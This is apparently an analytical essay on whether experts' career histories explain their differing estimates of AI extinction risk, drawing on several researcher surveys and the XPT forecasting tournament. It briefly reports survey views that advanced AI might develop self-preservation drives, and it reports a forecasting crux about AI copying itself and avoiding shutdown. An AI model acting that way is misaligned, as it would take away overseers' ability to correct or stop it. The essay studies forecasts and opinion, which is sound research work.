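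The short careers also limit what we can learn from the timeline result. If half the respondents had spent five years or less in their main area, we can use the survey to compare people with two years of experience to people with eight, but we can learn much less about people with thirty. The chip designer from the earlier example would have received an invitation only if she had recently published at an AI venue.

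### Older surveys

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, analyzed a survey they ran mostly in the autumn of 2019. They wrote to 2,652 authors from two large machine-learning conferences, and 289 gave forecasts usable in a regression. The regression estimated how each of several traits related to the forecast time until machines could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, holding the other traits fixed.

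The fullest version of the regression included these predictors:

- gender;
- years since the respondent's first degree, and the region where they took it;
- citation count;
- whether they worked in academia;
- which of the two conferences had accepted their work;
- familiarity with AI safety;
- how good or bad they expected the technology to be for humanity;
- how the survey had worded the forecasting question.

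Career length, measured as years since the first degree, had no significant effect. The estimate pointed toward earlier dates for people with longer careers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if long experience made people doubt fast progress. But the coefficient (−0.070) was smaller than its standard error (0.087), so the result is compatible with a modest effect in either direction.

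The wording of the question mattered more. Half the respondents estimated how likely the technology was to exist by certain years, and the other half estimated how many years it would take for that likelihood to reach certain levels. The second group's forecast times were about 43% shorter. (Zhang and colleagues report 57%, but that is a coefficient on a logarithmic scale, which must be converted to get a percentage.) The researchers caution that none of their significant results, including this one, would remain significant after a standard correction for testing so many predictors at once.

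The regression also showed almost no relationship between how good or bad respondents expected the technology to be and when they expected it, which is a reason to treat timeline forecasts as only indirect evidence about risk. Zhang and colleagues could have looked at danger directly, because 373 people had given probabilities for outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. They compared those answers between survey years and between definitions of the technology, but not between people with longer and shorter careers.

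An earlier survey by Grace and other colleagues, run in 2016 and published in 2018, may have found a difference between veterans and newcomers. According to a footnote in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, the survey found that respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations, and that both traits were associated with "more optimistic views" on when HLMI would arrive. If "optimistic" means sooner, veterans in 2016 expected HLMI later than newcomers did, which would fit the idea that slow progress makes people expect more slow progress. But a one-sentence summary is weak evidence, and neither the 2019 nor the 2023 survey found a significant difference of this kind.

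An even older survey compared senior researchers' views of risk with those of other groups. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom wrote to the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, whom they describe as "senior and older than the average academic", and to three other groups. They asked how likely it was that HLMI, if it ever existed, would be extremely bad for humanity in the long run, and how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI.

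| Group | Responses | Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | Median probability of greatly surpassing humans within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 8% | 50% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 6% | 55% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 18% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 24% | 90% |

The senior authors were much less worried than the people at the conferences, and they expected slower progress after HLMI. This fits the claim about experience, but members of the Greek association, who only had to be published researchers, gave similar answers. These two groups, of 29 and 26 people, are too small to separate 8% from 6%. The conference groups had also chosen to attend events that Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted, some of them on this subject, so interest in the subject explains the pattern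 at least as well as seniority does.

Surveys like this can also miss the people whose views we most want to know. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had been criticizing AI research since at least 1972, refused to fill in the questionnaire. He told Müller and Bostrom that any discussion of imminent superintelligence "shows no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". The survey therefore has no estimate from someone who had watched AI disappoint people for four decades. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, to see whether their views were different, but only three then answered.

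Disagreement over this risk is much older than the careers of most people now working in AI. Müller and Bostrom also describe a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. About half of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. AI was then less than twenty years old, so nobody had a long career in it. Experts therefore can't disagree only because they have lived through different amounts of AI's history, although these scientists had presumably worked on other things first.

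### Controllable tools or uncontrollable agents

Field looked for patterns in experts' beliefs rather than their careers. His 111 respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, and their answers fell into two clusters. People in the first tended to see AI as a controllable tool. They agreed that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and agreed that it will develop drives such as self-preservation.

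A career could plausibly affect someone's risk estimate by leading them to the tool view. Field describes people with this view as seeing AI as comparable to other software, which would make them more likely to apply what they learned from ordinary programs. He also found that people who held the agent view were less likely to work in engineering roles. However, he can't tell whether engineering work leads people to the tool view or people who already hold that view become engineers.

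He found that familiarity with AI safety concepts was more clearly related to views on risk. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

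A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.05 and −0.40. Field also had people read a short passage about AI, usually a warning about the dangers of AI or other technologies, and their views hardly changed. This is some evidence against the idea that skeptics simply haven't heard the arguments, although a five-minute passage is a weak test of it.

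The largest gap in the survey is between AI safety researchers and everyone else. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But the survey included only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship program in Cambridge that Field had also joined. The gap could easily be a selection effect, so it is weak evidence about how a career changes anyone's judgment of the risk.

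The academics in Field's sample had a median of about five years in machine learning, much like the respondents to the AI Impacts survey. He plotted years of experience by profession but didn't report whether experience was related to views of the risk.

### Comparing professions

If people's work shapes what they expect from AI, economists, computer scientists and employees of AI companies might make different forecasts. We can check this with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its 339 experts answer five or six forecasting questions a month, explain their reasoning in writing, and can win prizes for accuracy. The panel consists of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

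Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of these professions on 68 forecasts from the first three surveys, for a total of 408 comparisons. They found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them (7.8%), while chance alone would produce about 20. Because the same people answered all the questions, a few unusual respondents could account for the excess. Economists were not consistently more skeptical than the others, and people in the AI industry were not consistently more excited.

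This is fairly good evidence against large differences between professions, but the forecasts are about how quickly AI will improve and spread. They cover things like scores on a mathematics test, electricity use and trips by self-driving cars, and none of the 68 is about the probability of a catastrophe. Profession is also a crude measure of exposure to past technologies, since an economist may have spent twenty years studying either the computer industry or medieval trade.

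LEAP's experts have longer careers than the people in the other surveys. They average 12 years of experience, and half have more than 10. Respondents to the first survey were slightly younger and less experienced than the population Murphy and colleagues wanted to represent, so they gave more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. This made little difference to the results.

The adjustment can't reveal much about the difference between someone with five years of experience and someone with thirty, because it raised the group's average experience only from 12 years to 13. Even if every extra year lowered someone's forecast by a full percentage point, the group's average would have fallen by only one point, so the result doesn't show that experience is irrelevant.

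In their written explanations, two experts drew opposite conclusions from recent AI progress. One wrote that what "we witnessed over these past 2.5 years" did not justify expecting rapid progress over the next five. Another called the last three years of progress "qualitatively immense" and thought that highly autonomous systems might follow. Both had watched the same systems appear over almost the same period, so the pace of AI progress they have lived through alone doesn't explain their disagreement. They may have compared that progress with different things, perhaps from earlier in their careers.

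Other experts mentioned disappointments. One said that Elon Musk had been talking about autonomous driving "for ages" and that the results had always fallen short of his promises. We can't tell from remarks like these whether the experts learned their caution at work or from the news. But the explanations run to hundreds of thousands of words, and researchers could count how often people with different careers appeal to past technologies.

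### A study that would answer the question

To test the claim properly, researchers would need each participant's risk estimate and a dated list of the fields they had worked in. People who didn't know the risk estimates would then score how fast each field's technology improved in each period and how far its largest jump departed from the earlier trend. The second score matters because progress can be fast and still come in small steps, as it did in the chip designer's career.

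Take the earlier example of someone with five years in machine learning who had spent the previous twenty maintaining databases. If the databases improved by 10% a year and her branch of machine learning by 100% a year, the average pace she has seen is

(20 × 10% + 5 × 100%) / 25 = 28% a year.

A colleague who has only ever worked in that branch, also for five years, has seen an average of 100% a year.

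The researchers would then estimate an equation of this form:

risk estimate = a + b × exposure + c × age + d × current field + e × current employer + f × familiarity + error.

If a higher exposure score means more years of incremental change, the claim implies that b is negative. The other terms control for rival explanations. For example, if people in industry give low estimates because of who pays them, the employer term should capture that effect.

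The field term must cover only a person's current field. Adjusting for every field someone had ever worked in would remove most of the differences in exposure that the researchers wanted to study. The most useful participants would be people who now do the same job but came from different fields, such as the aircraft-engine designer and the genome sequencer from the earlier example, if both had since joined the same machine-learning lab.

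Familiarity with the arguments about AI risk is harder to deal with. It is partly a result of worry, and it could also be one of the ways exposure affects risk judgments, if people from slow-moving fields see no reason to read about AI risk. Adjusting for it would then hide some of the effect, so it is sensible to report the results both with and without the adjustment.

The study should also measure whether respondents believe AI will keep improving gradually, since this belief supposedly connects experience to risk estimates. The AI Impacts survey already has a suitable question. Respondents read an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, then rate how likely the argument is to be broadly right. The median answer in 2023 was "about even". If experience has the claimed effect, people with long exposure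 to incremental change should find the argument less likely, and this should account for much of their lower risk estimates.

Even a study like this could not rule out selection without some measure of how people saw such risks before their careers began.

### Why one survey can't separate age from generation

Exposure is worth measuring directly partly because age alone is hard to interpret. In a single survey, a person's age determines their year of birth, just as career length determines year of entry. Researchers therefore can't separate the effect of getting older (the age effect) from the effect of belonging to an earlier generation (the cohort effect).

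Suppose a survey finds that risk estimates fall by 0.2 percentage points for each extra year of age. People might lower their estimates by 0.2 points a year as they get older, with no difference between generations. Or people might never change their estimates, but those born each year might give estimates 0.2 points higher than those born the year before. Or people might lower their estimates by 0.5 points a year, while those born each year give estimates 0.3 points lower than those born the year before did at the same age. All three explanations would produce the same survey results, so a larger sample would not help to choose between them.

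When researchers repeat the survey, events between rounds can also change the answers, which is called a period effect. Different combinations of aging, generation and events will always fit the data equally well, so researchers have to make an assumption that doesn't come from the data, such as that aging by itself has no effect.

Measuring pace directly avoids much of this problem. We still can't tell whether the remaining gap between young and old comes from age or generation, but the claim doesn't depend on that.

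### How many people the study would need

A correlation measures how closely two things go together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 or −1 for a perfect one. The relationship between career exposure and risk estimates is probably weak, because many other things affect what people think about AI. A correlation of 0.1 would be a reasonable target. In the 2023 survey, extinction estimates had a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 23 percentage points. If career lengths had a standard deviation of six years, a correlation of −0.1 would mean that an extra decade of experience went with a risk estimate about 4 points lower. Experience would explain only 1% of the variation between people, but 4 points is large compared with the median estimate of 5%.

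To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about this many people:

n = (2.80 / arctanh r)² + 3.

For r = 0.1, the formula gives a sample size of about 780. We can also use it to find the weakest correlation that each existing sample had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Sample | People | Weakest correlation it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
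| Field | 111 | 0.26 |
| Zhang and colleagues, regression | 289 | 0.16 |
| LEAP, all experts | 339 | 0.15 |
| Grace and colleagues, respondents whose PhD start year they looked up | 369 | 0.15 |
| Grace and colleagues, main extinction question | 1,321 | 0.08 |

Only the last of these samples is large enough to detect a correlation of 0.1 reliably. A correlation of that size could go undetected in the others, so the lack of a reported relationship in them is only weak evidence that none exists.

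The full study would need more than 780 people because exposure overlaps with age, field, employer and familiarity, which the study has to adjust for. If these factors together predicted half of the variation in exposure, the study would need about twice as many people to measure the same effect equally well. If they predicted 80% of it, as they might if exposure were just a count of years, the study would need about five times as many, or 3,900. Scoring the pace of each field would match the claim more closely than counting years, and it would also require fewer people, since pace probably overlaps with age much less than career length does.

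Careless answers would also add to the variation in risk estimates. Few people have a settled probability of human extinction in mind, and someone who answers 5% today might answer 10% next week. If half of the variation in estimates were noise like this, a true correlation of 0.14 would be measured as 0.1. Asking each person twice, a few weeks apart, would show how much of the variation is noise.

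A simpler check is possible now because Grace and colleagues have put the anonymized responses to the 2023 survey online. Unless the anonymizing removed respondents' time in the field, anyone can compare it with the 1,321 answers to the main extinction question, adjusting for region and employer. If people with longer careers gave clearly lower estimates, that would be the first solid evidence for the pattern the claim describes, although it wouldn't explain the pattern. If they didn't, a large effect of career length among AI researchers would be unlikely. We would still know little about people who spent thirty years designing chips or aircraft engines before they thought about AI, because hardly any of them would have received the survey.

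## Why did AI experts and superforecasters disagree about extinction?

In the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions, where the answer is often that little changes. That experience may help explain the gap, but it doesn't fit all of the results, because the superforecasters also expected very capable AI within decades. They doubted that it would transform or destroy the world soon afterward.

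The organizers designed the tournament to compare subject knowledge with forecasting skill, not to compare careers, so it is an inference that career exposure played any role.

### Four months of argument

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, divides its 169 participants into 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But her table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so the 80 and 89 are probably swapped. Most of the experts specialized in something other than AI, such as nuclear weapons or biological risks. The experts' 3% estimate comes from only 29 people.

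Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes its four stages in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage the organizers merged the two kinds of team, and in the fourth each team looked at the others' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning throughout and wrote more than five million words.

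Accuracy is hard to reward when the answer won't be known until 2100, so for dates after 2030 the organizers instead rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts. They also gave prizes for good written arguments, so participants had a reason to try to change each other's minds.

In the tournament, an AI catastrophe meant AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive.

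| Median estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio was 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100. The superforecasters placed only about 8% of this century's risk before 2050, while the experts placed about 37% there. Ratios of medians describe a group only roughly, but these differ enough to show that the groups disagreed partly about timing.

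The 200-fold gap deserves little weight, because people handle tiny probabilities badly. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cited the organizers' survey of the public, in which people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee replied that the wording had probably mattered less to tournament participants, but that the organizers hadn't spent much time on the problem when they designed the tournament.

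Members of each group also disagreed with one another. Hadshar reports separate medians for the fifth of each group who were best at predicting other people's forecasts. The five AI experts in this subset had a median extinction estimate of 0.24%, so at least three of them gave lower estimates than the median superforecaster, although half of all the AI experts said 3% or more. The sixteen superforecasters in the subset had a median of 0.088%, so at least eight of them gave less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters.

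Even near the middle of the ranking, the superforecasters' answers were far apart. The median was 0.38% for all 88 superforecasters, but 0.225% for the 78 who answered a follow-up survey. Leaving out ten people can move the middle of a ranking by at most five places, so superforecasters ranked about five places apart gave answers that differed by a factor of 1.7. A difference in experience between AI experts and superforecasters can't explain variation like this among the superforecasters themselves.

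Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence confirming what they already think when an embarrassing result is unlikely. That might explain why the disagreement persisted but not how it arose, since veterans and newcomers could both reason this way.

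### What superforecasters have experience of

Superforecasters emerged from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Karger's examples of the questions include who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be, and whether a certain country would see protests. The scoring penalized confident mistakes steeply. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best methods of combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts.

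Scoring of this kind can favor people who expect little to change. Suppose that only 10% of the events in a tournament happen, and that each forecast is scored by squaring its distance from the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so that lower scores are better. Someone who says 10% every time averages

0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09,

while someone who says 30% every time averages 0.13. The second person expects upheaval too often and is less likely to become a superforecaster.

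After a year or two of such questions, a superforecaster has a lot of evidence that the world changes less than people expect. The chip designer from the earlier example learned something similar from thirty years of steady progress. The same expectation worked well on the XPT questions that have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change on those questions.

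The resemblance is loose, though, because the questions Karger mentions are about politics and markets. People can learn from a forecasting tournament, but they are also selected by their scores, and someone who had always expected little to change could have scored well from the first week.

Superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk were lower than experts' by about the same ratio for nuclear weapons as for AI. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at about 0.5%, roughly seven times the superforecasters' 0.07%. If superforecasters had learned something specific about how technology improves, the gap should be larger for AI than for nuclear weapons, which have existed since 1945. For natural causes such as asteroids, where the geological record gives everyone the same base rate, the two groups' estimates were almost identical, at about 0.004%.

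Participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks, which suggests the disagreement reflects something broader than views about technology. Superforecasters may generally expect disasters not to happen, perhaps because they learned to in tournaments, or people who choose to study disasters may be more pessimistic in general. The nuclear comparison is weak evidence by itself because it includes only about ten nuclear experts.

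### Capable AI without upheaval

Superforecasters and experts both expected machines to do remarkable things within a few decades, so they didn't disagree about extinction simply because superforecasters expected AI to improve slowly. Superforecasters did expect progress to take longer. They forecast advanced AI in 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts, and expected an AI system to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050, compared with 2038 for the experts.

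Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. This counts against the idea that they were mainly extrapolating from fast recent progress, since they would then have expected more of it in the next few years. However, superforecasters did expect slower progress than experts on the AI benchmark questions that have since resolved.

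The two groups were much further apart on economic growth. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The world economy has usually grown by 2% to 4% a year in recent decades, so 15% growth would be a sharp break from the past. The superforecasters could accept that a machine will write bestsellers and still doubt that the rest of the economy will speed up. A survey that covered only timeline forecasts would miss this form of the belief that change is incremental.

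The follow-up survey offers another way to separate timelines from risk, because participants had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. AGI here means cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labor, or that have changed the world as profoundly as that would.

| Median estimate among those who answered the follow-up | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' estimate as a multiple |
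|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Assuming that AGI arrives somewhat narrows the gap between the two groups' extinction forecasts, but extending the forecasts from 2100 to 2200 narrows it much more. Even assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters placed only a third of the risk through 2200 before 2100, while the experts placed six-sevenths of it there. The superforecasters apparently expected decades or more to pass between the arrival of a machine that can do anyone's job and human extinction. The exact ratios are unreliable because only 23 experts answered the AGI questions, which asked about extinction from any cause.

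The written arguments give less support to an explanation based on the pace of change. Many of the reasons for low estimates in Hadshar's summary concern something else. One team argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely difficult, because two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand live in uncontacted tribes. Others thought that people would not hand critical systems to AI, or that regulation would work. The argument closest to lived experience was that AI researchers had made bold predictions before and been wrong.

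Hadshar lists arguments that advanced AI might emerge suddenly, but none that it would have to advance gradually. Participants who argued for sudden emergence cited GPT-3, an early language model that could do simple arithmetic nobody had programmed into it. Analysts had to condense a great deal of text and may have left out an argument for gradual progress. People also seldom argue for an assumption they all share, so the lack of a recorded argument is only weak evidence that nobody assumed AI would have to advance gradually.

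### Who becomes an expert on AI risk?

AI experts may be more worried than superforecasters because people who already worry about AI go into AI risk work. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members consider AI a leading danger. Many experts probably heard the case for worrying about AI from friends before they started a career in it.

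The tournament may have further selected for experts who were worried about AI. According to one commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Spending months making predictions about the end of the world is a familiar hobby for superforecasters but a stranger thing to do for researchers with full-time jobs. The researchers who signed up and stayed may therefore be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The commenter proposed giving participants personality tests to check this.

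However, this kind of selection is unlikely to explain the whole 3%. Most researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had not made a career of AI risk, yet their median answer was 5%, far above the superforecasters'. Their question was broader, though, and had no deadline.

Another possible cause, which Field favors, is that the superforecasters presumably knew less about AI safety than the AI experts did. If that explained the gap, months in mixed teams should have narrowed it, unless the two groups learned little from each other.

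Participants' accounts suggest that little real discussion took place in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). One participant remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting what felt like more than a week for comments, and by then no longer remembered the details well. This person's teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames." Another kept wanting to set up calls, because comment threads seemed unsuited to such complicated questions. A third suggested that strong team identities had made people stubborn. The XPT is therefore a weak test of whether better arguments or more knowledge could have closed the gap.

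### A closer look with 22 people

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute made a second attempt, with fewer people and a focus on AI alone. It recruited eleven skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, along with eleven concerned participants, all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and people in the effective altruism movement had referred the concerned participants.

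The median skeptic put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10% at the start of the project and 0.12% at the end. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their forecasts. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, because the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

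The Forecasting Research Institute also found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well. But a commenter on its report noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the point that group had listed first, that "non-extinction requires many things to go right." Suppose six things must all happen, each with a probability of 80% given the ones before it. The chance that all six happen is 0.8^6, or about 26%. If disaster requires all six, its probability is about 26%, but if survival requires all six, the probability of disaster is about 74%. Two people could agree on this arithmetic and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about which outcome requires all six things to happen.

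It is not unusual for a project of this kind to fail to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who worked with their intellectual opponents on other subjects. When asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had run studies together, but nobody can run a study now of what will happen in 2100.

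The groups then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. They focused on questions whose answers would be known by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes. The participants expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

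That figure is low partly because the skeptics doubted that the alarming answers would occur. According to Karger, they gave about a 1% chance that evaluators would find those abilities, but said that such a finding would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. For the estimates to be consistent, a negative result would have to lower theirs only to x, where

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%,

so x is about 0.09%. The skeptics therefore expected almost no change on average, although one piece of evidence could have made them ten times as worried. Their low estimates came with a willingness to respond to demonstrations, which is how an engineer might treat a fault that someone describes but nobody has yet produced.

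The concerned group would also worry less if evaluators found no such abilities by 2030, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. Both groups would treat uneventful years as evidence, but they disagreed about how much evidence the years so far provided.

The question of whether their peers changed their minds was also highly informative for both groups. People spend their careers around colleagues as well as technology, so colleagues who share an opinion could produce the same pattern that the claim attributes to the pace of change.

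### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups nearly agreed when the institute asked about the next thousand years. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity by then, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Severe harm included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction.

The groups didn't differ much about when powerful AI would arrive, either. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. The typical skeptic evidently expected people to live alongside such machines for centuries and remain in charge. The institute lists this expected delay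 among the things it still wants to explain.

The question about severe harm had a later deadline than the one about extinction, and it also covered miserable futures with plenty of survivors. The near agreement could therefore mean that the groups see the same danger and differ only about when it will come, or it could result from the broader question. If the skeptics thought the risk of severe harm was the same every year, a 30% chance over a thousand years would imply about 0.036% a year, or 2.7% by 2100. Their estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than twenty times lower than that. Either they expected the danger to grow after 2100, or much of their 30% was for harms short of existential catastrophe, and we can't tell from the medians how much each contributed.

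The skeptics seem to have expected gradual change, but not to have trusted people to correct every problem along the way. Someone who trusted people to keep correcting AI's faults indefinitely would not give a 30% chance of severe harm, although even reliable correction could fail at some point in a thousand years. If a career like the chip designer's leads people to reason as these skeptics do, it may make them think they have more time, but not that they are safe.

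### Whose background is the better preparation?

Unlike most AI experts, the superforecasters have measured forecasting records. They are used to starting from base rates and to seeing persuasive stories turn out to be wrong. A commenter on the 2023 project argued that long, complicated arguments about the future usually fail, and that an argument should lose credibility when it doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records. The commenter also thought the superforecasters had less at stake. A superforecaster who decides that the risk is 2% loses little, while someone who has devoted a career to preventing extinction would lose the sense of doing some of the most important work in history.

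The AI experts can reply that the superforecasters' record comes from a different kind of question. Karger says that most of the evidence on how to forecast well comes from questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, and 0.38% is far below that range. Forecasters who expect little change also do well until a large change happens, and few happen during a tournament that lasts a year or two. People who study AI systems have a better chance of recognizing an unprecedented change. Even the skeptics accepted that base rates are harder to use for unprecedented events, where the choice of reference class is unclear.

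Accuracy on the questions resolved so far was unrelated to participants' views of long-run risk, so the record doesn't yet favor either side. For *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy used both groups' estimates of future biological catastrophes. He called the tournament's forecasts the "gold standard" but added that they weren't necessarily correct.

The Forecasting Research Institute attributes part of the disagreement to worldview. It found that the skeptics assumed the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. That trust could be a result of the positions themselves. Nothing like AGI has ever existed, so a skeptic can appeal to the historical record, while a concerned person needs a longer argument to explain why the future will be different.

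The institute wants to know whether the same people would treat theoretical arguments differently in other debates, and whether professional training affects their answers. This would help test the claim about experience. If the skeptics who had worked in steadily improving fields distrusted theoretical arguments on every subject, and more than other skeptics did, their careers would be a plausible reason. If the concerned participants trusted such arguments only about AI, their trust would look more like a result of their worry than a cause of it.

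## Have experts changed their views as AI sped up?

Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers brought their forecasts of human-level AI forward by 13 years, but their median estimates of extinction risk stayed the same. If working through gradual progress keeps risk estimates low, living through sudden progress should raise them. Repeated forecasts are therefore one of the better tests of this claim, especially when the same people answer twice.

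### Why it helps to ask the same people twice

Suppose the chip designer from the earlier example put the risk of extinction at 0.5% in 2022 and at 2% in 2026. Her temperament, education and year of birth are the same as before, so they can't explain the rise by themselves. In simplified form, each of her answers is

estimate = personal baseline + effect of experience so far + effect of information so far + noise.

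Subtracting the first answer from the second removes the baseline:

change in estimate = effect of new experience + effect of new information + change in noise.

This also removes much of the selection effect, because whatever drew her to chip design rather than AI safety is part of her baseline. Some of the effect remains, since someone who went into safety research out of alarm about AI may also react more strongly to each new model.

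The effects of experience and information are harder to separate here, because everyone lived through the same years and could read the same news. If every expert's estimate rose by two percentage points, we couldn't tell whether working through those years had affected the experts more than reading the news alone would have.

If experience of technology works like experience of inflation, newcomers should have revised their estimates much more than veterans. The main results of the surveys below don't compare the two groups, so they show how far experts' views moved but not whether career exposure affected the change.

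### Forty-nine researchers, 2016 to 2019

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey of AI researchers. They received 84 replies and could match 49 people's HLMI forecasts from the two surveys. As far as they knew, no one had previously asked the same people twice to forecast AI progress.

Between 2016 and 2019, the date by which the group gave HLMI an even chance of arriving moved from 2062 to 2076, or from 46 years away to 57. The change was not statistically significant, and a few unusual answers in a group of 49 could have caused it. It is still a little surprising, because the group had just lived through three productive years for machine learning.

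The 2019 survey also went to researchers who had not answered in 2016, and they expected 13 of 18 specific milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. For example, the date for an AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. The 2016 survey asked when a leading lab could reach each milestone, while the 2019 survey asked when someone would publicly do so. That change should have made the dates later, so the earlier dates reflect a real difference in expectations.

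Yet the new respondents expected human-level AI in 2060, about the same as the 2058 forecast made in 2016, although the definition had changed slightly. There was also no significant correlation between when people expected the milestones and when they expected human-level AI. Seeing rapid progress on particular tasks apparently didn't persuade researchers that a machine able to do everything was much closer. This resembles the finding that people who had experienced good stock returns bought more stocks but not more bonds.

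Comparing the 49 matched researchers with their own earlier answers also keeps differences in who replied from distorting the result. Only 14% of those who replied to the second survey had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't, and in these surveys researchers educated in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner. That may be why the matched group's 2016 forecast was 2062, while the forecast for all respondents was 2058. Comparing the group's 2019 forecast with everyone's 2016 forecast would have overstated the shift by four years.

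The survey provides less evidence about risk, because Zhang and colleagues combined the recontacted and new researchers' answers about how good or bad the long-run effects would be. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is "on balance good", the average expectation was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Earlier dates, similar risk estimates

The AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023 came just before and after a much more visible burst of progress, including the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In the six years before the 2022 survey, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Grace and colleagues report that it then moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months.

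| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which HLMI has an even chance | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of being able to do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
| Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, median | 5% | 5% |
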